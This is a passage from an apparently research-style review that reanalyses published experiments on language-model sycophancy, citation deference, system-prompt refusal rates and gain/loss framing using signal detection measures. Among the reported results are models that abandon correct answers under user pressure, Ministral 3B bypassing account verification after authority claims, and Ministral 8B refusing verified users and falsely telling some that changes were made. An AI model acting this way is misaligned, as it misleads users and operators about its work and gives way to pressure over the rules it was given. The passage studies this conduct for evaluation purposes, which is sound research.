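| GPT-6 Luna | .46 | .04 | 1.64 | 0.92 | .67 | .14 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
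| Ministral 14B | .83 | .53 | 0.89 | −0.51 | .86 | .78 | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 8B | .84 | .56 | 0.85 | −0.56 | .91 | .81 | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | .79 | .55 | 0.68 | −0.47 | .93 | .97 | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3B | .90 | .74 | 0.62 | −0.95 | .86 | .74 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .99 | .99 | – | – | .98 | .96 | – | – |

Across all four types of pressure, the GPT-6 models had a d' between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9, and their c was negative, meaning they conceded easily whether or not the user was right. Llama conceded in at least 96% of conversations in both sets, so it refused too rarely to determine whether it can discriminate. In the neutral control it changed only 4% of its correct answers, so the pressure caused the concessions.

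The GPT-6 models accepted the fewest corrections of the seven, so they would have looked worst if every user in the experiment had been right.

The GPT-6 results also show a threshold moving with very little change in sensitivity. Under plain disagreement, Luna Pro conceded to 40% of users who were right and 3% of those who were wrong. Under persistence, it conceded to 83% and 21%. Repetition made the model more willing to concede to both groups, lowering the threshold (c) from 1.08 to −0.07, while sensitivity (d') rose only from 1.63 to 1.72.

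The four types of pressure used by Basta and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the evidence has equal variance, which they did not test. If the types differ only in the threshold they produce, they give four points on one ROC curve. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a slope of about 1.0 for Luna Pro and 0.9 for Luna. Equal variance predicts a slope of 1, so the assumption looks reasonable for these two models.

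More reasoning didn't clearly improve discrimination. Luna Pro, which reasons more than Luna, did about as well as Luna under every type of pressure. But Luna Pro also runs with a hidden preamble of about 1,425 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Are the two sets of questions comparable?

As in Seo and colleagues' data, the hits come from questions the model first got wrong, which are probably harder for it. These questions differ from the ones it got right even before the user suggests an answer. When the user only asked Ministral 14B to double-check, it changed 39% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones, giving a d' of 0.91 and a c of 0.74. Under plain disagreement, d' was 0.89 and c was −0.51. Ministral 3B shows the same pattern, with d' going from 0.53 to 0.62 and c from 0.52 to −0.95. Disagreement made these models much more likely to change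 their answers, but being given the right answer apparently didn't help them recognise it. The comparison is rough because the neutral request doesn't name a rival answer.

For the GPT-6 models, d' was 0.69 and 0.86 in the neutral control and about 1.6 under plain disagreement, which suggests that they check the user's answer. However, they changed so few answers in the control that the two control values are imprecise.

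How researchers choose questions can reverse the sign of d'. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. If these are treated as the false-alarm and hit rates, d' is negative for three of the four models. Qu and colleagues suggest that the same difference in difficulty may limit how much peers can help. They also didn't screen for stable answers. Their result therefore doesn't establish that models are more likely to follow bad advice than good advice.

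Mistakes in the answer keys could matter too, especially for strong models. GPT-6 Luna Pro gave a stable wrong answer to only 167 of the 1,777 usable questions. If the key is wrong for some of those, the model was right to keep its answer, but the experiment counts that as a miss. This would make the GPT-6 models look more stubborn and less discriminating than they are. However, a strong model may easily reject the fixed wrong answer that the user urges, which would raise its d'. The gap between the GPT-6 models and the others is large enough that I expect it would remain without these problems, but its exact size means little.

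### What a cited textbook does

Five of the seven models had a lower threshold (c) when the user cited a textbook than when an unidentified user simply disagreed. The shift in c ranged from −0.23 for GPT-6 Luna to −0.93 for DeepSeek. Citations also lowered discrimination (d') in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models.

A threshold shift poorly explains the lower d'. For Ministral 14B, the ratio (1 − H)/(1 − F) rose from .36 under plain disagreement to .62 under citation. An equal-variance threshold shift would have lowered the ratio, and all-or-none deference would have left it unchanged. With unequal variances, a threshold shift could explain the rise only if the evidence were about five times as spread out when the user was right as when the user was wrong.

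But the textbooks in the experiment were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, a flaw that could distort this result. A model that recognises real books could use them as a clue, which would raise d', so the true loss might be larger than the measured fall. A real book might also count against a user who is right. Each question drew its book from a pool of five for its subject area, so a biology question could come with a textbook on quantum mechanics, and a model that knows what is in the book may be better able to tell that it doesn't support the answer.

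To separate the two, an experiment has to pair both real and invented sources with both true and false claims. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) did this with seven models, although its prompts presented a claim and its citation together instead of disputing an earlier answer. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points, and real citations raised it in six. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the one model that both studies tested, the increase was 3.2 points with invented citations and 2.8 with real ones, so whether the source existed made little difference.

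In three of the seven models, invented citations also reduced errors on false claims. If errors are rejections of true claims and acceptances of false ones, Claude Haiku 4.5's d' fell from 1.42 without a citation to 1.33 with an invented one, while c rose from 0.25 to 0.59. The citation mostly made the model less likely to accept claims, the opposite of what Basta and colleagues found when a user cited a book in an argument. The effect of a citation seems to depend on the model and on how the citation is used in the conversation.

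### Stronger wording added little

In conversations with a single user message, only Ministral 14B conceded more often when the message was rated stronger. For the GPT-6 models, each extra point in rated strength roughly halved the odds of a concession.

When the user escalated over three messages, models were most likely to concede to the first message in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and question set. This is weaker evidence about the effect of forceful wording, because a conversation reaches its third message only if the model has already refused twice. The single-message results avoid this problem, and they also give little sign that forceful wording makes models more likely to concede.

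### Telling a model to revise only on evidence

Basta and colleagues then tested an instruction that might be expected to improve discrimination. It tells the model to re-check its answer when the user insists or claims expertise, and to change the answer only if the re-check or a specific argument supports the change. If the user gives no reason, the model should ask for one. They compared this instruction with no special instruction and with a generic warning not to simply agree with the user. The table shows some of the results when the user claimed authority.

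| Model | Instruction | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | .61 | .07 | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Revise only on evidence | .32 | .01 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | .99 | .97 | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generic warning | .97 | .79 | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Revise only on evidence | .38 | .11 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3B | None | .88 | .62 | 0.84 | −0.72 |
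| Ministral 3B | Revise only on evidence | .87 | .78 | 0.33 | −0.93 |

The instruction raised GPT-6 Luna's threshold without reliably improving d'. Under plain disagreement, d' fell from 1.64 to 1.27. False alarms in the authority condition almost disappeared, but the model also rejected about half of the corrections it would otherwise have accepted.

The instruction's value depends on how often the users who object are right. It prevents about 6 wrong concessions for every 100 mistaken users who claim authority, but blocks about 29 corrections for every 100 correct ones. If the two errors are equally bad, the instruction helps only when fewer than about one in six of these users is right. That could well be true for a strong model answering easy questions, but it is less likely when the users are experts.

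Llama's measured d' rose from 0.23 to 0.93, but the first figure is too imprecise to establish how much its discrimination improved. At the original false-alarm rate of .973, a model with a d' of 0.93 would have a hit rate of .998. Llama's was .986, a difference of roughly two answers in a set of about 140 questions. The 95% interval for the original d' runs from −0.40 to 0.91, so Llama may have discriminated nearly as well all along, with a threshold too low for the test to show it. The generic warning produced a similar d' and kept almost all of the corrections.

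Llama's response to citations is the better evidence of a real improvement. With the generic warning, its hit rate was .94 and its false-alarm rate was .89. With the evidence instruction, the rates were .97 and .70. A threshold shift can't lower false alarms without also lowering hits. But the cited books were invented whenever the user was wrong, so the instruction may have made Llama better at noticing unfamiliar books rather than at judging the answers.

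Ministral 3B's concession rates barely changed under most types of pressure, but under authority pressure it conceded to more of the mistaken users. Its lower d' under authority pressure may indicate a loss of discrimination, but the overall test for this model was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Conceding an answer and breaking a rule

A model that easily abandons its answers might also be easy to talk into breaking rules. To test this, Basta and colleagues had the same models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message showed that the user's verification was valid. The user applied similar pressure.

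Five of the models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and carried out at least 98% of the legitimate requests. Ministral 3B made it without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely did so, but it refused half of the verified users and falsely told a fifth of them that it had made the change.

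Llama's willingness to concede almost any answer therefore didn't carry over to this task, probably because the system message established who was right, while nothing in the question-answering conversations did. All the scenarios came from a single template, so the models might do worse where the rule or the evidence is less clear.

### Helpful and misleading nudges

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine mostly older models on 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. Each model answered the questions without pressure and, in a separate prompt, after a short note saying that experts, or most respondents, favoured one option. The notes came in three strengths and supported either the right or the wrong option. With three system prompts, this made 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses in all.

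This tests disagreement less directly, because the model never has to defend an answer it has already given. The experiment also had no control in which the model answered again without a note, so some of the changes may be random.

Kim and Flanigan measured how often a misleading note made a model abandon a right answer (F here) and how often a helpful note made it correct a wrong one (H). They compared models by the ratio H/F, which tends to rise as a model becomes more reluctant to change its answer. The next table adds d' and c, calculated from their published rates for the strongest notes.

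| Model | Factual: H | F | Published ratio | d' | c | Moral: d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .209 | .064 | 3.26 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .208 | .083 | 2.43 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.21 |
| Mistral-24B | .545 | .251 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .483 | .334 | 1.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .606 | .471 | 1.32 | 0.34 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
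| Llama-3.2-1B | .711 | .679 | 1.05 | 0.09 | −0.51 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .416 | .424 | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | .223 | .266 | 0.85 | −0.14 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | .217 | .293 | 0.75 | −0.24 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

On factual questions, GPT-4o has by far the highest ratio, but Mistral-24B has a slightly higher d'. The difference in d' is well within sampling error, since GPT-4o got only about 150 factual questions wrong. The two models seem to discriminate about equally well, but GPT-4o changes its answers much less often. If GPT-4o's threshold were lowered to give it Mistral's false-alarm rate, its hit rate would be about .52, close to Mistral's .545.

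The two Qwen models gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Half of the factual questions came from a benchmark of common misconceptions, so some of these models' wrong answers may be hard to change.

### Moral questions with answers no better than chance

On moral questions, the average hit rate (.368) and false-alarm rate (.371) were almost identical, and d' averaged 0.00 across the nine models. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. They suggest that models can check factual claims against something they know but have no comparably firm standard for moral claims.

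A simpler explanation is that the models' first answers matched the answer key only 50.3% of the time on average, and no model scored above 53.4%. Since there were only two options, every note that counted towards H or F urged the option the model hadn't chosen. A hit therefore differed from a false alarm only in whether the key disagreed with the model's first answer. If the key agrees with the model about half the time, the right and wrong first answers are close to a random split of the same questions, and the model will change both kinds about equally often, however good its moral judgment is.

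A model with accuracy near 50% could still have a d' above zero. It could, for example, be right on 70% of the questions where it was confident and 30% of the others, and then give up mostly the answers it was unsure of. But it would have to be wrong more often than right when unsure, which would be odd. The factual results also fit the simpler explanation that near-chance accuracy leads to a d' near zero, since the two models with factual accuracy closest to chance, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, also had a factual d' near zero.

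The low accuracy is suspicious. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark of people's judgments about short everyday situations, and models have scored much higher on it in other studies. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) reports that GPT-4 judged 96% of individual justice items and 92.5% of individual duty items correctly, in small samples. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of .77 to .93 in English for 13 open models, including two of the Llama models in the table, on the four parts of ETHICS that Kim and Flanigan used. *JETHICS* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 94% and GPT-4o-mini 91% on the commonsense questions in a Japanese ethics dataset, with eight examples in the prompt. Those two models scored 48.6% and 47.9% on moral questions overall in Kim and Flanigan's experiment.

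Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguous questions by looking only at those where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. About 67% of the moral questions met this condition. Coin flips would produce 18%, so the models evidently weren't guessing independently. Yet their answers to these questions matched the key only 51% of the time. The models may have shared a preference for one option letter, which would give 50% accuracy because each letter was correct equally often. Alternatively, the conversion to two options may have garbled some of the questions or labels. Until someone repeats the experiment with moral questions that the models mostly get right, it provides very little evidence about whether they can recognise a good moral correction.

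### Reasoning step by step and judging independently

Two further prompts changed how readily the models followed the notes. One asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. The other told the model not to conform to outside consensus unless the provided evidence supported it. The table gives averages across the nine models on moral questions; d' and c were calculated for each model before averaging.

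| Prompt | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .368 | .371 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | .510 | .507 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Judge independently | .172 | .163 | 0.04 | 1.24 |

The two prompts moved the threshold in opposite directions. Both left d' near zero, but first answers were at chance, so no prompt had much opportunity to raise it. The average ratio rose from 1.04 to 1.18 under the independence instruction, but that increase comes from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which followed 1.1% of helpful notes and 0.4% of misleading ones. Without that model, the average is 0.98.

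The factual questions would be a better test, but the published figures for the two prompts are mostly ratios. The independence instruction raised the average factual ratio from 1.59 to 1.95. Kim and Flanigan take this as a sign of better filtering, but a stricter threshold could have the same effect. Halving GPT-4o's false-alarm rate with no change in d' would raise its ratio from 3.3 to about 4.0.

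Reasoning step by step made six of the nine models more likely to abandon a moral answer that matched the answer key. GPT-4o followed 56% of misleading notes from moral authorities when it could reason at length, compared with 10% without reasoning. Kim and Flanigan had a model classify 500 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong concession. Of those on factual questions, 35% reached the right conclusion but then gave the note's answer, while in 63% the reasoning itself went wrong. The first pattern looks like the model deferred when choosing its answer, and the second looks like a change in the evidence it was using. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so these classifications only hint at which happened.

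### Rebuttals that persuade and rebuttals that correct

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how eight models responded to a rival answer from another model. They either presented the rival answer as a user's reply or asked the model to judge the two answers side by side. The table shows four of their conditions. The published "correction rate" is H − F, and d' and c are averages of the values for each model.

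| How the rival answer appeared | H | F | Correction rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | .56 | .31 | 24.6 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| User's reply, with full reasoning | .66 | .45 | 21.1 | 0.64 | −0.19 |
| User's reply, answer only, asking the model to assess it | .32 | .16 | 15.2 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| "The answer should be X" | .93 | .76 | 17.1 | 0.89 | −1.32 |

With full reasoning in both cases, the models accepted the rival answer more readily when it was attributed to a user, but their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones barely changed. The lower correction rate mostly reflects the lower threshold for accepting the rival answer.

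The flat assertion "The answer should be X" persuaded the models 84.5% of the time, more than any other rebuttal, yet it had one of the lowest correction rates. Kim and Khashabi conclude that it produces indiscriminate agreement. Its d' is the highest in the table, which seems to contradict them, but neither H − F nor d' is reliable here. H − F falls when the threshold is extreme, and d' is imprecise because five of the eight models accepted more than 97% of the correct rebuttals. Unequal variance could also have raised d'. A slope of about 1.17 for z(H) against z(F) would account for the whole difference between the last two rows.

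The difference in c between those two rows is much harder to explain away. Both messages gave the rival answer without an argument for it. When the models were asked to assess that answer and consider their own earlier analysis, they accepted 32% of correct rival answers and 16% of incorrect ones. When the user just asserted the answer, the models accepted 93% and 76%.

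## Experiments that change the wording around a request

Wording can change a model's response even when no user is pushing for a particular answer. For example, a developer might rewrite the standing instructions, or someone might describe the same odds as a chance of success instead of a chance of failure. The best-controlled experiments keep the test item fixed and vary only the wording around it.

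### System prompts and refusals

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. They treated unsafe requests as the signal trials and refusing as the positive response.

The prompts gave eight kinds of instruction, such as to answer directly where possible, refuse unsafe requests, ask about unclear requests, rely on evidence or offer safe alternatives. Each kind had three levels of clarity: a vague statement such as "Be safety-first when responding", explicit conditions, and explicit conditions plus a rule for doubtful cases.

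The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Kind of system prompt | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .014 | .188 |

Average c was lowest under "refuse" prompts (.302) and highest under "answer" prompts (.553), and all 13 models shifted in that direction. For a model with the average d' of 2.37, going from "refuse" to "answer" prompts lowers the refusal rate from 81% to 74% for unsafe requests and from 7% to 4% for safe ones. The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt wording, with d' ranging from 0.98 to 4.08 across models.

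The effect sizes slightly exaggerate the contrast between c and d'. The threshold effect is still between two and three times as large when measured by how far z(H) and z(F) move. The 0.25 difference in c moves both by 0.25, while the largest reported difference in d' between kinds of prompt, 0.21, requires each to move by only about 0.1. The differences in d' also varied in direction from model to model, so a prompt could improve discrimination in one model and harm it in another without changing the average much.

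Clearer prompts lowered c from .506 to .435 and then .363, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Clarity probably wasn't the cause. Many of the clearer prompts' rules for doubtful cases told the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, even in kinds of prompt whose vague versions never mentioned refusing, so the model probably refused more because of this added instruction.

### What counts as a refusal

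Gupta and Tanwisuth counted everything except an outright refusal as a non-refusal, including clarifying questions and offers of safe help. Asking why the user wants dangerous information therefore counts as a miss, just as providing it does.

Counting clarifying questions as non-refusals can lower d' without the model becoming any less safe. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, for a d' of 2.49. A new prompt then leads it to replace a quarter of its refusals, of both kinds, with clarifying questions. The refusal rates fall to 60% and 3.75%, and d' falls to 2.03, although the model complies with no more unsafe requests than before. Only the prompts about clarifying (2.28) and evidence (2.25) had significantly lower d' than the "answer" prompts, and both kinds encouraged the model to ask questions. The small effect of prompts on d' may therefore come largely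 from the scoring.

The labels came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was given each response without the request. One person checked 105 responses and agreed with the final labels on 69%. Agreement on whether a response was a refusal was higher, because 15 of the 33 disagreements were between safe help and plain compliance, which both count as non-refusals. Six disagreements were more serious, because the person labeled the response safe help and the model labeled it a refusal. All 105 responses came from the three frontier models, so nobody checked the labels for the ten open models that supplied most of the data.

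The ranking of the frontier models means very little because they were tested on so few requests. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models. Of the 28 requests that all 13 models received, 8 were unsafe. If a model consistently refused seven of those eight instead of all eight, its d' would fall by about 1.3, which is more than the gap between Gemini (4.08) and Claude (2.88).

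The main result holds among the ten open models alone, where the kind of prompt had an effect of .063 on d' and .360 on c. Unequal variance isn't a serious worry because the threshold moved so little. Even if the plot of z(H) against z(F) had a slope of 0.8, a shift of 0.25 in c would change the computed d' by only about 0.06.

### Judging a statement or judging a speaker

*From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) changed who seemed to be making a claim. It used 790 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. In one version, the model read a statement that a given answer to the question was correct, and judged whether the statement was correct. In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the answer, and the model judged whether Speaker 2 was correct.

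The published accuracies on correct and incorrect answers are enough to calculate d' and c. The positive response is "correct".

| Model | Statement: H | F | d' | c | Speaker: H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .60 | .20 | 1.11 | 0.30 | .75 | .33 | 1.13 | −0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | .57 | .10 | 1.47 | 0.57 | .75 | .22 | 1.48 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .74 | .24 | 1.33 | 0.04 | .84 | .36 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
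| Llama 3.2 3B | .35 | .20 | 0.45 | 0.61 | .37 | .22 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .31 | .17 | 0.49 | 0.73 | .26 | .15 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

This is one of the cleanest threshold shifts in the research on language models. When the claim came from a speaker, c fell by 0.36 to 0.52 in the first three models, while d' changed by 0.05 or less. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly stricter, and its d' fell by 0.08, which is within sampling error.

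Rabbani and colleagues report an average change in accuracy of 9.24 percentage points, and describe GPT-4o-mini and Mistral as sycophantic. That average counts both gains and losses as damage. Mistral's accuracy over both kinds of answer rose from 73.5% to 77.0%, because it had been too strict about statements and the speaker version brought its threshold almost to the midpoint. Gemma started near the midpoint, so the shift did not improve its overall accuracy.

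The models may have been responding to the strength of the claim rather than deferring to the speaker. Calling something "the correct answer" to a question is a stronger claim than giving it as an answer, because it suggests that no other answer would be acceptable. A model could reasonably accept the weaker claim more often. Having Speaker 2 say "The correct answer is" would test this.

The wording of a request can even change which question a model answers. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, because earlier work had suggested that models struggle to acknowledge a user's false beliefs. It found that this weakness shrank or disappeared under some phrasings, and traced it to models checking whether the claim was true when the task was to track what the user believed. Scoring such answers with d' would show a loss of sensitivity even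 if the model was good at judging whether claims are true.

Rabbani and colleagues also told the models "The previous answer is incorrect" and asked them to re-evaluate. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on true statements then dropped from 60.2% to 5.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 31.3% to 0.1%. But the researchers challenged only correct answers, so these figures don't show whether the models had become worse at judging.

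The challenge was also ambiguous, because "the previous answer" could mean the model's verdict or the answer it was judging. A model that took the phrase to mean the answer it was judging would tend to settle on "incorrect" whatever it had said before, so some of the apparent giving in to pressure may have been a misunderstanding. The data fit this reading. In both versions, all five models kept a larger share of their right "incorrect" verdicts than of their right "correct" ones. When judging statements, for example, Mistral kept 73% of its right "incorrect" verdicts and 5% of its right "correct" ones.

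*DialDefer*, a follow-up by the same group (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues), calls the difference between the two versions "dialogic deference" and introduces a score for its direction. Recording the direction improves on averaging the size of the changes.

### Having to write the answer as well

Assistants that remember a user's preferences have to decide when to use them. Someone who likes jokes probably doesn't want any in a letter to a court. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked four open models to mark each stored preference "Apply" or "Suppress" for a given request, and counted "Apply" as the positive response.

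The task had three versions. In the first, the model only marked the preferences. In the second, it then had to write "Task completed." In the third, it then had to write a full answer to the request. The correct mark was the same in every version. The researchers measured the model's decision before it wrote anything else, so only the instruction to write an answer could have affected that decision.

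The measure was the log-probability of Apply minus the log-probability of Suppress. The instruction to write an answer raised it for all four models on all three sets of test questions, by between 0.30 and 5.17. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, one of the three sets, it rose by 3.03, which multiplies the odds of Apply by about 21. The instruction to write "Task completed." had little effect on three models and made the fourth, Gemma-4-31B, less likely to apply preferences.

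Hits and false alarms generally rose together. With a shortened instruction to write an answer, Ministral-3-14B's false-alarm rate on BenchPreS rose from .21 to .45, and its hit rate rose by 26 percentage points. Jang and colleagues regard such joint increases as a sign of bias rather than lost sensitivity. However, a joint increase doesn't rule out lost sensitivity, because all-or-none deference also raises both rates while lowering d'.

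Their better evidence is the area under the ROC curve, which they calculated from the continuous scores. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the change in area stayed within the margin they had set for noise. But the area fell in nine of the 12, by up to .068, and the margins were as wide as .122. Near the top of the scale, a small fall in area can also correspond to a large fall in d'. Under the equal-variance model, if the area falls from .99 to .95, d' falls from 3.3 to 2.3.

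An earlier comparison in the same work gives more reason for caution. Its prompts were less closely matched, and it recorded the marks that models actually gave. When Gemma had to answer as well as decide, its hit rate on BenchPreS fell from .88 to .64 and its false-alarm rate rose from .01 to .10, reducing d' from 3.5 to 1.6. A threshold shift can't explain that drop. Qwen3.5-27B showed a smaller change of the same kind. The instruction to answer does move the threshold, but it can't be said to leave discrimination intact in every model.

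### Moving the threshold back

Jang and colleagues undid the shift by estimating its size on a fifth of the data, separately for each model and test set, and subtracting it from the scores on the rest. The table shows the results on RPEval-Ex, a test set whose prompts state the preferences explicitly.

| Model | H before | H after | F before | F after | d' before | d' after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
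| Ministral-3-8B | .66 | .63 | .45 | .30 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Ministral-3-14B | .89 | .84 | .34 | .24 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | .98 | .95 | .27 | .21 | 2.67 | 2.45 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .99 | .99 | .25 | .25 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

On average, d' hardly changed, as expected from a correction that only moves a threshold. Accuracy rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in the first three models, because they had been applying too many preferences and most of those in this set should have been suppressed. Gemma's shift here was only 0.30, so there was little to correct.

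The alternative is to ask for the decision in a separate call and then give the model its decisions when it writes the answer. On BenchPreS, another model scored the leakage of unwanted preferences from 1 to 10. Scores were above 9 when the models wrote answers without marking the preferences first, and between 1.1 and 3.3 with separate calls. But on the set where models had to infer preferences from past conversations, both Ministral models leaked slightly more with separate calls than when they decided and answered together.

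### The same odds as a gain or a loss

People often prefer a sure thing to a gamble when the options are described in terms of what will be saved, but prefer the gamble when the same options are described in terms of what will be lost. Two recent experiments found that language models also respond to this difference in wording.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of each decision gave the chance of success, such as 80%, and another gave the equivalent chance of not succeeding, 20%. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or say they were uncertain.

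The advice changed category in 32.4% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". It switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. In at least 92% of the changes, the loss wording led to the less favourable advice. A threshold shift would produce this pattern on a scale from no through uncertain to yes.

Changing the wording changed the advice in 21.6% of cases for Qwen3-VL-235B and up to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Random variation explains few of these changes. In a smaller test with three models, the advice changed 7.1% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 34.3% of the time when the wording was switched. Stating both probabilities in every prompt cut the changes to 6.7%, while telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them cut them only to 22.8%.

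Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models choices between a sure option and a gamble. In one, the sure option saves 200 of 600 people and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving them all. The loss version describes the same sure option as 400 people dying. With no other information, all six models chose the sure option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

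The researchers then let the models read two to four short cards with details about the options. In every model, the gap between the wordings was smaller with two cards than with none. The cards mostly counted against the gamble, so they made the sure option more popular under both wordings. But the gap shrank partly because the sure option was already close to 100% under the gain wording and had little room to rise. For three of the models, the result looks different when the gap is measured in z values instead of percentages.

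| Model | Sure option, no cards: gain / loss | Gap in points | Gap in z | Sure option, two cards: gain / loss | Gap in points | Gap in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 1.36 | 98% / 81% | 17 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 1.69 | 96% / 60% | 36 | 1.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 2.64 | 99% / 55% | 44 | 2.20 |

The z values are imprecise near 100% because each percentage comes from only 120 runs, but the wording seems to have kept most of its influence in these models. In Qwen3 235B, the gap shrank on both measures at two cards, from 69 points to 2 and from 2.64 to 0.17 in z, then grew again as the model read more. GPT-4o-mini's gap at four cards was 66 points, larger than with no cards.

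### Why these studies can't measure sensitivity

The gap in z measures how strongly a model's choices depend on the wording, and ideally it would be zero. It has the same form as the formula for d', but it doesn't measure sensitivity. In the choice about 600 people, both options save 200 on average, and a cautious person and a bold one could reasonably choose differently. Chandramouli and Gernand accordingly treat choosing the sure option as a preference, not a correct answer. Without a correct answer, there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so neither d' nor c is defined.

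Stating both probabilities made the models more consistent, but consistency alone doesn't show that this remedy improved their answers. A model that always answered "uncertain" would be perfectly consistent and useless. Zhang and colleagues also note that advice can be stable and still be bad.

One solution is to include choices with a clearly better option. For example, the sure option could save 200 people, while the gamble would save at least 250 in some trials and at most 150 in others. Taking the gamble is then right in the first kind of trial and wrong in the second, however anyone feels about risk. Each choice would need to be presented in both wordings.

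Suppose a model takes the better gamble 70% of the time and the worse one 10% of the time under the gain wording, which gives a d' of 1.81. Under the loss wording it takes the worse gamble 36% of the time. If only the threshold has moved, it should now take the better gamble about 93% of the time. If it does so only 75% of the time, d' has fallen to 1.03 and the loss wording has made the model worse at telling better gambles from worse ones. Strong models would probably get such simple choices right every time, so the numbers would need to be harder to work out, for instance by having them depend on several stages of a plan.

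Another approach, which needs no right answers, is to vary the gamble's chance of success from very low to very high and plot how often the model takes it, much as Dong and colleagues did with their evidence scores. If the loss wording shifts the curve sideways, the model is accepting worse odds than before, and if it flattens the curve, the odds affect the model's choices less. The slope doesn't measure how good those choices are, but losing responsiveness to the odds would be a fault under almost any attitude to risk. Zhang and colleagues already have advice at four probabilities, from 20% to 80%, so they could fit such curves to their existing data.

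Experiments can also use recorded human decisions in place of right answers. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives a model a post and a reply, and asks whether the reply would change the view in the post. The model either plays the person who wrote the post or judges as an outsider, and human labels determine which replies count as persuasive. This design provides hit and false-alarm rates under both wordings. However, d' then measures how well the model predicts people's reactions rather than how well it recognizes correct replies, since a persuasive reply may be wrong.

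## Published remedies for sycophancy, rescored

Unlike the studies of gain and loss wording, most work on reducing sycophancy uses questions with right answers, but it often tests models only with users who are wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on artificial examples that taught them to disagree with users' incorrect claims. They judged the training mainly by how much it reduced the models' agreement with users, much as early evaluations of the inoculation games focused on false headlines.

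Several later studies also measured whether treated models still accept corrections, which helps show whether a remedy improved discrimination or only raised the threshold.

### Fine-tuning models to disagree

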